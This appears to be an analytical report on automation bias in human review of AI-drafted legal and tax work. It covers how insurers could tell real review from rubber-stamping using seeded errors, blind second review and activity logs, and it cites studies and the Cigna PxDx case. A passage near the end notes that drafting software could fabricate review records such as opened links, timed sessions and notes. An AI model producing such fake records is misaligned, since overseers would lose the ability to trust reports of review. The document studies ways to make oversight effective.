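AI output is usually well written even when it is wrong. LSJ's *The sirens song of GenAI* reports that researchers at the University of Wollongong observed "verification drift", in which users start out cautious but gradually come to trust the polished answers. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats the idea that fluent language makes automation bias worse as plausible but not directly tested.

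Errors are harder for lawyers to catch when the cited source is real. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) reports one public defender's view that legal research tools often cite cases that do not support the stated principle. A reviewer can discover an invented ruling in a minute by searching for its name, but has to read a real ruling to discover that it is about something else.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* says that reviewers defer more when checking is difficult. It also says that AI explanations do not reliably reduce this deference and can increase trust in wrong answers. An explanation adds fluent text from the same source. The law students had a link to the passage in the court file, which is better than an explanation. For the tax memo, a link to the tribunal's own record would help a reviewer far more than a paragraph on why the ruling applies.

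### Incentives and accountability

Accountability can reduce automation bias, depending on what people are accountable for. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka and colleagues found that people made fewer errors from automation bias when they expected to have to justify their accuracy or overall performance. A firm that monitors only how quickly partners approve memos does not hold them accountable for either.

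Some lawyers don't check AI output even though they are already accountable to courts and regulators. Scientific American describes an Alabama attorney who was told that he had cited a made-up precedent, promised that it wouldn't happen again, and cited more nonexistent cases in the next sentence.

Paying for accuracy also becomes harder as AI improves. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that if pay depends only on whether the finished work is correct, the cost of keeping a person's effort above zero grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. The reason is that effort changes the result only when the AI has made a mistake:

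> Smallest bonus that makes review worthwhile = cost of the review ÷ (error rate × increase in detection rate)

In the premium model, real review costs about £1,190 for each extra error it catches, so a reviewer who cared only about money would need a bonus of that size for every correct document to review properly. If the error rate fell from 2% to 0.5%, the bonus would have to be about £4,760. No firm would pay that, especially since most of the money would go on documents the AI had already got right.

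A penalty for each missed error works the same way and looks cheaper because the firm seldom has to impose it, but the firm can only penalise errors it discovers. If it discovered only the 1 in 2,000 missed errors that lead to claims, the penalty for each would have to be about £2.4 million. Firms that review well must therefore rely mostly on their reviewers' professional pride and habit. A firm that wants to pay for vigilance would do better to test reviewers with known errors than to wait for claims.

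### From the laboratory to the office

Errors were much more common in these experiments than they would be in a good firm's work. They affected 22% of the drafts that the physicians edited, half of the cases given to the misled group in Pakistan, and 30% of the radiologists' later mammograms. Because of the prevalence effect, reviewers in practice may catch a smaller share of errors.

Other differences tend to make experiments understate how well professionals catch errors. A participant has no client to lose and no regulator to fear. A tax partner knows the client, can telephone a colleague, and may notice that a tribunal would never have reached the supposed decision. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) raises the problem of low stakes in discussing an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues. Management consultants who used AI on a task just beyond its abilities finished faster but were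 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than those working without it. They may have trusted the AI too much or seen little reason to check an answer that nobody would act on.

Evidence from working clinics suggests that the laboratory figures are about right. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 16 clinics in Kenya that used an AI assistant in 2024. They found actively harmful recommendations in 115 cases, and the harmful advice reached the final record in 67 of them. The clinicians therefore kept it out in about 42% of these cases, though they may have ignored some of the advice without recognising the danger. The assistant also removed risks from the clinicians' own notes in 118 cases, so it did not necessarily leave the clinics worse off.

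Specialists may be better at catching errors. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a trial in which cardiologists usually identified the AI's hallucinations, and the AI and cardiologist together made fewer errors. The cardiologists themselves reported how many responses contained clinically significant hallucinations, so that count could leave out any they missed.

The evidence on accountants is less developed. Holmstrom and Peters's *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?* proposes two experiments to test whether automation makes auditors less motivated and their later judgements worse. In law, Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* describes a randomised study of about 100 law students. The study examined how well they reasoned and revised a memo, not whether they caught known errors.

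An insurer could reasonably start by assuming that reviewers in professional firms catch 40% of errors in AI output, with a wide margin of error. It could then expect a firm that claims 80% to support the claim with its own results.

### When the AI makes fewer mistakes

Better AI makes fewer errors, but those that remain may be harder to find, and reviewers may pay less attention. The next example combines these effects using invented numbers, starting with the careful firm's 400 faulty drafts out of 20,000. Of these, 300 contain obvious errors, such as a made-up ruling, and 100 contain subtle ones, such as a real ruling that doesn't support the advice. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 50% of the subtle ones, or 80% overall.

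A better model then reduces the faulty drafts to 100. It eliminates most of the invented rulings but makes almost as many subtle mistakes as before.

| | Obvious errors in drafts | Subtle errors in drafts | Detection rate | Obvious errors that reach clients | Subtle errors that reach clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 300 | 100 | 80% | 30 | 50 |
| Better model, same attention | 20 | 80 | 58% | 2 | 40 |
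| Better model, reviewers half as likely to catch each error | 20 | 80 | 29% | 11 | 60 |

If reviewers stay as attentive as before, 42 errors reach clients instead of 80, even though the detection rate drops. If their attention falls by half, 71 errors reach clients, and more of those are subtle than under the old model. In that case, if a subtle error costs the insurer twice as much on average as an obvious one because it takes longer to discover, the insurer's expected loss is almost exactly what it was before, although the AI makes 75% fewer mistakes.

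When a firm buys a better model, an underwriter should therefore ask whether the firm still checks the output as carefully. The firm will have less reason to, because finding each error now costs more. Even if reviewers stay fully attentive, the £333,000 review costs about £5,750 per error caught, up from about £1,040 with the old model.

At some point checking stops being worthwhile. Lijo derives the error rate below which a worker who counts all the costs should no longer check:

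> Threshold = average time to find an error ÷ (cost of an error that gets through − cost of fixing it)

If finding an error takes five minutes, fixing it takes ten minutes, and dealing with one that gets through takes ten hours, the threshold error rate is 0.85%. Above that threshold, a worker who knows the true error rate checks less as the AI improves, and the share of faulty work that gets through stays the same. Better AI makes the work faster but no more accurate until the worker stops checking altogether.

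The error rate at which checking becomes worthwhile is far lower when a client has a lot of money at stake. If an error in the tax memo were certain to cost the client £400,000, and a reviewer's time costs £100 an hour, checking would be worthwhile if the AI made at least one such error in 48,000 memos. The adviser's own threshold is higher because the insurer pays all but £25,000 of the loss.

Lijo also tested what happens when an AI reviewer is given too low an error rate for the model that drafted the work. When the stated rate was one-tenth of the true rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. This isn't direct evidence about people, but a partner who believes a salesman's accuracy figures could also check too little.

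### Citation checkers and second models

Firms can also use software to check the AI's work. A simple citation checker can determine whether each ruling exists by looking it up in a database. An AI checker can also assess whether the ruling supports the point it is cited for, but it makes mistakes of its own.

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested five AI models as checkers on 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs after inserting errors into them. GPT-5, now an older model, caught 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of warnings that are correct, was 55.0%. If both figures were calculated the same way, about 41% of its warnings were correct. All five models struggled with subtle errors.

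AI tools that check code are improving quickly. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, found that the best one caught 71.9% of known bugs in public software projects, up from 47.7% for a model five months older. It also caught 64.2% of the bugs that people had missed in the original review and discovered only after accepting the code. Performance fell sharply on a large company's private code, where a reviewer more often needs to know about the rest of the project. A tool that did well on published court cases may have the same difficulty with private client files.

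Combining human and AI review doesn't always help. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers received AI-written reviews. The developers found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time. The AI had redirected their attention. The law students probably gained more because their assistant led them to evidence on questions they already had to answer.

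The next table compares the options for the firm with the better model and 100 faulty drafts. The rates are again invented. Suppose a checker flags 60 of the faulty drafts and wrongly flags 5% of the 19,900 sound documents. People catch 80% of the real errors in the documents it flags and, as before, 58% in the rest.

| Method | Documents a person reads | Errors caught | Cost of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
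| Automated checking alone | 0 | 60 | None, but the software blocks or changes 995 sound documents |
| A person reads only flagged documents | 1,055 | 48 | £17,600 |
| A person reads everything, without a checker | 20,000 | 58 | £333,000 |
| A person reads everything, with flags | 20,000 | 71 | £333,000 |

Reading only the flagged documents catches almost as many errors as reading everything, at about a twentieth of the cost. It also reduces the prevalence problem, because one in 18 flagged documents contains an error, compared with one in 200 overall. Reading everything with the flags shown catches the most errors, but only if reviewers still read the unflagged documents properly. If they become half as likely to catch errors in those documents, the number of errors caught falls to 60, barely more than with no checker.

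*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) used a simulation of American food benefit payments to show the risk of checking only the cases that AI flags. Under that approach, 21 jurisdictions reached their target, even if the AI found every error it was capable of detecting. When ordinary review continued alongside a weaker AI, 25 reached it. The AI could not detect some errors however well it performed, and only people checking unflagged cases could find them.

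### Rewarding detection or a person's presence

An insurer's losses depend on how many errors get through, whoever or whatever catches the rest. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) observes that a lawyer's certification shows that a review took place, but that the review's effectiveness depends on failure rates nobody has measured. An insurer that gave a discount only when a person reads every document would give it to a firm whose partner reads everything for tone and catches no errors, and refuse it to the firm that catches 48 errors for £17,600.

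Involving more people doesn't guarantee that errors are caught either. *Flow-by-Flow* describes a case in which neither the lawyer who cited nonexistent authorities nor the trial judge caught them. The judge relied on them in an order that an appeal court later set aside.

One argument for human review is that somebody must answer for the advice. Regulators insist on this, as the Solicitors Regulation Authority did when it required named solicitors to take responsibility for Garfield's output. That is a good reason to name a responsible person but a weak reason to lower the premium, because naming someone doesn't prevent claims unless that person catches errors. A client may also be paying for the adviser's judgement about whether to sell a division, which a citation checker does not provide.

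A more serious objection is that AI models share some errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems check the papers. The best system caught 71 errors and all of them together caught 93, so using a second model can help a great deal. But the seven errors that every system missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information from a paper.

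*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in AI checkers of clinical notes. The checkers scored a flawed note lower than a correct version 79% to 94% of the time if the flawed note contained added or altered facts, but only 50% to 63% of the time if it was missing a fact. Guessing would achieve 50%. The checkers improved when they first listed every fact from the consultation and then looked for each one in the note, but the best method still caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions.

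People are not especially good at catching omissions either. Fox and colleagues cite research in which physicians caught between a quarter and a third of them, about the same share as for other errors. In another study they cite, clinicians with the source beside them found 50.4%. But people do not seem to share the software's blind spot, so their checks catch some of what it misses.

A shared blind spot could also bring an insurer many claims at once. If the models overlook an exception to the tax relief, every firm that drafts and checks with them might leave it out of its advice. An insurer could reasonably pay extra for human review that looks for omissions, and much less for a person who repeats the software's citation check.

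## Which records separate real review from rubber-stamping

A colleague's approval looks the same whether they read the memo and missed an error or never read it at all. To tell the two cases apart, an insurer needs a record that real review usually produces and rubber-stamping usually doesn't.

An insurer also needs to know whether a record shows that a review happened, that it was competent, or that it reduced losses. The first is the easiest to establish and means that somebody opened the memo and examined it. A review is competent if the reviewer catches a good share of the material errors, but even a competent reviewer doesn't reduce losses if the drafts were already right. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework by researchers from several disciplines, sets the hardest of these standards: effective oversight "reduces occurrence and severity of harms". Most of the records that firms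 already keep show at best that a review happened.

### How far a record should change an insurer's mind

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a record favours real review over rubber-stamping:

> Likelihood ratio = chance of the record under real review ÷ chance of the record under rubber-stamping

The insurer multiplies its earlier odds by this ratio:

> New odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

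Suppose an insurer thinks a firm is equally likely to be reviewing or rubber-stamping. Suppose also that a sign-off appears in 99% of real reviews and 95% of rubber-stamped ones. Finding a sign-off then multiplies the odds of real review by 0.99 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.04, which raises its probability from 50% to 51%.

A missing sign-off is more informative than a present one. It occurs in 1% of real reviews and 5% of rubber-stamped ones, a likelihood ratio of 0.2, so it lowers the probability that a review was real from 50% to 17%.

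More paperwork hardly helps. Suppose 95% of reviewing firms and 90% of rubber-stamping firms have a written policy, and 90% and 80%, respectively, have training certificates. With the sign-off, the three ratios multiply to 1.24, which gives a 55% probability that a firm really reviews. That is probably too high, because multiplying assumes the records are independent, and firms that write policies tend to keep certificates too.

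These percentages are invented, like most of those below. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in real workplaces, so an insurer would have to estimate the figures from the firms it insures.

### Nine records, from weakest to strongest

The order in this table is a judgement based on how easily a rubber-stamping firm could produce each record and how much the record reveals about errors. The last two costs come from examples worked out later.

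| Record | What it captures | How a rubber-stamping firm produces it | Cost | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written policy | The firm's rules | Copies a template | A few hours | Staff ignore it, or a careful sole practitioner never wrote one |
| Training certificate | Attendance, or a passed quiz | Staff click through the course | An hour or two per person | The course taught AI, and the error is in tax law |
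| Sign-off click | Someone with the login approved the document | Clicks | Seconds | One person approves a whole batch |
| Time on the document | How long the window was open | Leaves the window open | Little, if software logs it | The reviewer was at lunch, or read a printed copy |
| Reviewer's notes | What the reviewer claims to have considered | Has AI write them | A few minutes per document | A good reviewer writes very little |
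| Edits and rejections | What the reviewer changed or stopped | Changes some punctuation | Little, if software keeps old versions | The AI made few mistakes |
| Sources opened | Whether the reviewer looked up the authorities | Opens every link without reading | Little, if the database logs searches | The error is something the memo left out |
| Blind second review of a sample | Errors that the first reviewer missed | The second reviewer doesn't read the documents either | About £12,500 | Both reviewers miss the same difficult errors |
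| Seeded errors | The share of known errors that reviewers catch | Finds out when the test is coming | About £1,000 for five | The planted errors are easier than the AI's own |

The records that are easiest to check are often weak evidence of real review. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe this trade-off under the EU's AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems. An auditor can quickly check whether a reviewer had training, but a firm could pass every item on such a checklist without its oversight being effective. Testing whether reviewers actually detect bad outputs would show whether the oversight works, but it is expensive, and the result may not apply in another setting. They suggest, as one solution, starting with the checklist and testing only where its results are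 unclear.

### The 1.2-second reviews at Cigna

The best-known dispute over review time involves an insurer's own reviewers. Cigna, an American health insurer, used a system called PxDx to find claims where the test or treatment did not match the diagnosis, and a company doctor then signed off on the refusal to pay. ProPublica reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that signing off on a batch of 50 refusals took about ten seconds.

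The number of refusals can help show whether review was real, even without timing data. According to an internal spreadsheet, one doctor rejected 121,000 claims in two months. If that doctor had worked 40 eight-hour days and done nothing else, each claim would have received an average of less than ten seconds.

An insurer could make the same calculation for a professional firm. If a firm produces 20,000 AI-drafted documents a year and its reviewers have a total of 1,000 hours to check them, they can spend at most three minutes on each, on average. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in AI applications, warns that review becomes ceremonial sign-off when reviewers have too much to check or the output is fluent enough.

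Cigna called ProPublica's reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. The company said it had built the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. In a class action by patients, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". In its fullest reply, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the relevant coverage policy and other basic information before approving a refusal.

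Average review time can mislead when the items are alike. A doctor who spent a minute confirming that one rule applied to 50 identical claims would average 1.2 seconds per claim, and the minute might have been enough. That defence is weaker if the insurer promised an individual decision. Cigna's plans said that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. In March 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected Cigna's argument that an algorithm could decide as long as a medical director "pushes the button" (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*). A professional firm that has promised review by "a qualified person" could face the same objection, although the ruling concerned health plans.

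For its ruling, the court assumed that the patients' allegations were true, so it did not decide whether the 1.2-second figure was correct. It also dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits. Three of the six patients could not pursue the claims about PxDx because they did not have the letter that, according to Cigna's evidence, every PxDx refusal produces. The missing record was decisive because the process was supposed to create it every time.

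By August 2026 only two named patients remained in the case. According to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the parties proposed to argue between October 2026 and March 2027 over whether the case could proceed as a class action. A similar case is under way in Connecticut. No professional indemnity insurer could afford to investigate an ordinary claim on this scale.

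### Time and activity

A very short review is strong evidence of rubber-stamping, but a long one is only weak evidence of real review. Suppose that 0.1% of real reviews of a ten-page memo take less than ten seconds, compared with 60% of rubber-stamped ones. Reviews that short are then 600 times as common among rubber-stamped reviews as among real ones, so seeing one lowers the probability of real review from 50% to 0.2%. If 90% of real reviewers and 30% of rubber-stampers keep the memo open for at least five minutes, a session that long is only three times as common among real reviewers, and it raises the probability from 50% to only 75%.

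An experiment with programmers supports giving some weight to time spent. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people an AI coding agent that sometimes delivered code with a planted defect, which the automatic checks available to participants did not catch. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task when they found the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Part of that difference is probably time spent repairing the code, so the difference in time spent looking may have been smaller.

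Looking busy was a poor sign that participants had found the defect. In successful tasks they spent more of the time not typing (62%, compared with 43% in the others), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably identify who had found the defect, and neither did confidence. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect survived, participants rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. A reviewer's sincere assurance that a document is sound may therefore be weak evidence.

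In these results, success was also more closely associated with checking the right thing than with checking something. Participants did at least one check beyond the compulsory one in all 28 successful tasks, but also in 37 of the 43 unsuccessful ones, so the rate was only 1.16 times as high in successful tasks. They produced evidence that could have exposed the defect in 26 of the successful tasks and 9 of the unsuccessful ones, a ratio of 4.4. These ratios compare success with failure rather than real review with rubber-stamping, but they suggest that an insurer should care more about what a reviewer checked than whether they checked something.

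That is why the table ranks a log of sources opened above time. If the log shows that the tax adviser's colleague searched the tribunal's own database for the ruling, he did the one check that would have exposed the error. An insurer knows to look for that search when it examines a claim, but before a claim it doesn't know where the errors are, so it can't tell which searches matter. Dissanayake and colleagues could judge the checks in their study only because they had planted the defects.

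Less time doesn't always mean worse review. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants used a new display that set out the task's requirements and the AI agent's assumptions. The display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. An insurer that tracked only time might have concluded they had become careless.

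### Edits, rejections and notes

A reviewer who never changes the AI's output may be rubber-stamping it, or the AI may rarely be wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) suggests comparing how often reviewers override the AI with its measured error rate.

Suppose a reviewer approves 500 documents without making a single substantive correction. A real reviewer catches 80% of errors and a rubber-stamper 10%.

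| Drafts with a material error | Chance of no corrections, real review | Chance of no corrections, rubber-stamping | Probability of real review, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.03% | 37% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 67% | 95% | 41% |

If a reviewer approves 500 outputs with few corrections, the insurer has strong evidence of rubber-stamping when the AI often makes mistakes, but very little evidence either way when it rarely does. Few firms know their AI's error rate on their own work, and without it an insurer can't interpret a low correction rate.

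A high correction rate is also ambiguous. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking correction rates, the reasons for rejections and the time spent on review, but warns that frequent correction is not necessarily good oversight and that somebody should also examine individual cases. A partner may rewrite every introduction to suit his taste without ever looking up a ruling. The insurer should count only substantive changes, such as a replaced authority or a different conclusion.

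Rejections also show whether the reviewer has the power that real review requires. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls oversight "fictional human oversight" when the reviewer has no practical ability to exercise independent judgement. It recommends analysing whether reviewers were able to alter outcomes. At a tax firm, an auditor could check whether a partner sent out memos that a junior reviewer had rejected.

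Reviewers' notes are weaker evidence of review than they once were, because an AI tool can now write plausible notes on a memo that nobody has opened. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers give reasons when they agree with the AI as well as when they disagree, and that auditors check a sample of the agreements for rubber-stamping. Requiring reasons is of little use without the audit, since an AI tool can write the reasons too.

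An auditor can learn more from a reviewer's notes by comparing them with another record. If the reviewer wrote "I searched the tribunal's database for the ruling at 3.40 pm and found nothing", the database's log should have a matching entry. A note such as "I considered the authorities carefully" is impossible to check. The auditor could also choose a few recent memos and ask the reviewer to explain his notes in person.

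### Reviewing a sample again

In a blind second review, another qualified person examines a document without seeing what the first reviewer concluded. The Houston Forensic Science Center does this with some firearms evidence. In its usual process, the second examiner can see the first one's notes and conclusions. In a blind verification, a manager hides these notes and conclusions and compares the two examiners' results afterwards (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019, *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*).

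At a professional firm, a second review of sampled documents measures the errors that the first reviewer let through, but such errors are rare. In the earlier premium model, 0.4% of the documents that leave the careful firm contain a material error, compared with 1.8% at the careless firm. If the second reviewer catches 80% of these errors, they would find an average of 2.4 in a sample of 750 documents from the careful firm and 10.8 in a sample of the same size from the careless one.

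Suppose a firm passes if the second reviewer finds no more than five errors in the sample. The careful firm has a 96% chance of passing and the careless firm a 4% chance. A careful firm is therefore about 23 times as likely to pass, and a pass raises the probability of careful review from 50% to 96%. At ten minutes per document and £100 an hour, reviewing the sample costs £12,500.

That is well over a third of the £32,300 a year that the careful firm should save in premium. That share rises as AI improves. If only 0.5% of drafts contain an error, the sample has to grow to 3,000 documents and costs £50,000, while the premium difference shrinks to £8,100. The sample also has to double if the second reviewer catches 40% of errors instead of 80%.

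Even then, the second reviewer may find fewer errors than expected, because the errors the first reviewer missed tend to be hard to find. Ghanem cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which people independently wrote 27 programs to do the same job. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance.

The second reviewer could also rubber-stamp the work, find no errors, and make the firm look excellent. The firm could guard against this by adding a few known errors to the sample.

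### Planting known errors

Seeding errors avoids the long search because the tester already knows where the errors are. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes a procedure for scientific work that a tax firm could adapt. The tester independently establishes the right answer and keeps a verified copy. They make one known change, such as replacing a ruling that supports the advice with one that does not, and put the altered memo in the reviewer's normal queue. Whether or not the reviewer catches the error, the tester must remove it before the memo reaches a client.

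Suppose a real reviewer catches 80% of the planted errors and a rubber-stamper 10%. Each error found is then eight times as likely under real review. Each error missed is 4.5 times as likely under rubber-stamping. If the reviewer finds three of five:

> Likelihood ratio = (0.8³ × 0.2²) ÷ (0.1³ × 0.9²) = about 25

| Errors found out of five | Likelihood ratio | Probability of real review, from 50% |
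|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0005 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.7 | 41% |
| 3 | 25 | 96% |
| 4 | 910 | 99.9% |

If preparing and removing each error takes two hours at £100 an hour, the test costs £1,000. It is about as informative as the £12,500 second review.

The insurer has to base its standard for real review on what good reviewers can do. In the experiments with known errors, experts typically caught about 40%. By that standard, finding two of five errors has a likelihood ratio of 4.7 and raises the probability that the review was real to 83%. An insurer that expected 80% would have counted the same result against the reviewer.

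Five planted errors are enough to expose most rubber-stampers but not to set a premium. A reviewer who finds three of the five has a measured detection rate of 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%. Planting about 100 errors would cost £20,000 and let the insurer estimate the firm's average detection rate to within about ten percentage points.

The test also needs sound documents for comparison. Otherwise, a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

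A more serious problem is that planted errors may be easier to catch than the AI's own. Ghanem proposes comparing the share of each that a reviewer misses. If a reviewer misses 20% of the planted errors but 60% of the AI's, the ratio is 3, and a premium based on the planted errors would be far too low. Measuring the second figure requires another way to find the AI's errors, such as a blind second review, so each method makes up for a weakness in the other.

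*VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents in drug development, likewise treats human review as a control whose timing, effectiveness and ways of failing need to be evaluated directly. Testing reviewers this way would be unusual in a tax practice, but airports and at least one forensic laboratory already do it.

### Test images at airports

Screeners who X-ray passengers' bags almost never see a real bomb or gun. Many airports therefore use software that projects a stored image of a weapon onto the X-ray of a real bag. The screener marks the bag as suspicious or lets it through, and the system records the result. This keeps screeners used to finding weapons, gives them regular feedback and measures their performance. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports must retrain and pass a test before resuming work if they fall below a minimum score.

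Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that screeners at one European airport detected 88% of the projected weapons. Earlier studies reported about 80% to 90%. These rates are far higher than the roughly 40% for errors in AI output, but a gun in a bag is a more definite target than a misapplied ruling.

The rates may also be too high because some of the images look fake. The researchers asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of them. After adjusting the sample, they found that 34% had a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe, or an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for loose items in trays and 8% for bags. The equivalent in a tax memo would be an invented ruling with an implausible name.

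The score also measures how well screeners find projected weapons. It can't show how many real weapons they miss, because nobody knows how many went through.

### When reviewers recognise the test

The Houston laboratory has made its tests harder to spot. A separate quality division creates fake cases with invented names and plausible offence dates, and sends them in through the police property room like real evidence. For drink-driving cases, it buys blood with a known alcohol content. From 2015 to 2018, the laboratory submitted 973 blind samples and completed 901. Its analysts recognised only 51 as tests.

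That effort matters because people perform better when they know they are being tested. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which laboratories made more errors on blind samples than on declared ones. *Blind testing in firearms* also warns that analysts may behave differently in declared tests, which could inflate their accuracy.

The next table shows how the five-error test, with a pass mark of three, weakens when reviewers recognise planted errors. It assumes that reviewers catch every error they recognise as planted, and that they catch the others 80% of the time under real review and 10% of the time when rubber-stamping. The second row uses roughly the Houston laboratory's rate. The third assumes that airport screeners recognise every image they would rate as unrealistic, which probably overstates the problem.

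| Planted errors that reviewers recognise | Real reviewer passes | Rubber-stamper passes | Probability of real review after a pass, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 0.9% | 99% |
| 6% | 95% | 2.7% | 97% |
| 34% | 98% | 33% | 75% |

Advance warning weakens the test just as much. If half of all rubber-stamping firms learn the week of the test and review properly until it is over, the ratio for finding three of five falls from 25 to 1.9, and the probability of real review is 66%. If all of them find out, the test can't separate real review from rubber-stamping. A firm could detect this by comparing scores from declared and secret tests.

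Even a secret test may briefly change how reviewers work. In the programming experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task came immediately after one with an obvious failure. When a task with correct code came in between, participants fixed only 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. But if a planted error makes a reviewer alert for only one or two documents, a tester who plants several close together will overestimate the reviewer's usual attention.

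### Once a measure earns a discount

All these ratios hold only if firms have no particular reason to produce the record, and a discount of £32,300 would give them one. Records that a careless firm can easily produce would then lose most of their value as evidence, as these invented figures illustrate.

| Record | Real and rubber-stamped reviews with the record, before the discount | After the discount | Change in ratio |
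|---|---|---|---|
| Memo open for at least five minutes | 90% and 30% | 95% and 90% | 3 to 1.06 |
| Detailed notes | 70% and 10% | 95% and 90% | 7 to 1.06 |
| Search logged for every authority | 80% and 5% | 95% and 70% | 16 to 1.4 |

The software that drafted the memo could also create the review records by opening the links, waiting five minutes and writing the notes. A careful firm would have to produce the same records, so the insurer would be paying careful and careless firms alike for paperwork.

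Some measures would encourage worse behaviour. A firm rewarded for a high rejection rate has a reason to use a worse AI tool, or to let reviewers reject sound drafts. At Cigna, medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases, which is easy to count, but not whether the refusals were right.

Complaints are also a poor measure. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx refusal, so a low number of appeals would not have shown that its doctors were usually right. A tax firm's clients are in a weaker position than those patients because they may not know there is anything to complain about.

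Seeded errors can also distort review if they are all of one kind. At the firm with 300 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones in its drafts, reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 50% of the subtle ones. If the insurer plants only invented rulings, the reviewers might concentrate on searching for names, and catch 95% of the obvious errors but only 20% of the subtle ones. Their test score would rise from 90% to 95%, but they would catch 305 of the firm's own errors instead of 320, and 80 subtle errors would reach clients instead of 50.

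Ghanem recommends keeping test sets secret and changing them regularly. American insurers would probably have to describe in their filings what earns a credit, but they could keep the particular errors and dates secret.

A blind second review is harder to prepare for because the insurer, or an auditor bound by confidentiality, can choose the sample after the documents have gone out. To do well, a firm has to review all its documents properly, since it doesn't know which ones will be in the sample. This may justify the higher cost when a large discount depends on the result.

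### Whether the review saved any money

A reviewer who catches 80% of planted errors is competent, but the insurer benefits only if there are real errors to catch. Suppose the AI makes a material error in 0.05% of the careful firm's 20,000 drafts. That is ten errors a year, of which the reviewers catch eight. If one in every 2,000 uncaught errors leads to a claim, and the average claim costs £150,000, catching those eight saves the insurer about £600 a year. Reviewers can also introduce mistakes, which won't show up in a test with planted errors unless it includes some documents without errors.

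An insurer can learn little about a firm's review from that firm's claims record alone, but it can learn much faster if it covers many firms. If it covered 100 firms of each kind from the original model, it would expect 4 claims a year from the careful group and 18 from the careless group. Chance is unlikely to produce a difference that large, although clients might take a few years to make the claims.

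Firms that do well on seeded-error tests may also have safer clients or more experienced staff, which could explain their lower losses. To separate the effects, an insurer could choose half its firms at random, pay for regular tests at those firms and compare the two groups' claims. If testing raised the average detection rate from 40% to 60%, expected claims would fall from 0.12 to 0.08 a year per firm. The insurer would need about 1,000 firms in each group for a year to have a good chance of detecting that difference, so several insurers might have to combine their results.

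## How to design an oversight attestation

An oversight attestation is a signed statement by a firm or reviewer that AI output was reviewed in a stated way. It is useful to an insurer only if a careful firm can make it much more easily than a careless one. Either firm could easily write "AI output is subject to appropriate human oversight," so that sentence doesn't help the insurer distinguish between them. A better attestation makes claims that could be proved false. The firm must also expect that somebody might check them and that lying would leave it worse off.

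### Who signs, and what would prove them wrong

A firm can attest once a year to all its work, attest to each document separately, or let an outsider test its reviewers. The costs below are for the invented firm that produces 20,000 AI-assisted documents a year.

| | Annual firm-wide declaration | Sign-off on each document | Independently tested control |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | A year's work | One document | How well reviewers catch errors in the work tested |
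| Who signs | Managing partner | The reviewer | The outside tester, alongside the firm |
| What would show it to be false | A widespread habit, such as approving documents in batches | Evidence that the reviewer never opened the document | A repeat test with a very different score |
| Cost to a careful firm | A few hours | About £5,600, at ten seconds each | About £4,000 for 20 planted errors |
| Cost to a careless firm, before any penalty | The same | The same | The same fee, plus a failing score |

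Only the test puts a careless firm at an immediate disadvantage. A careless firm can provide the declaration and the sign-offs as easily as a careful one, so their value depends on the penalty for lying.

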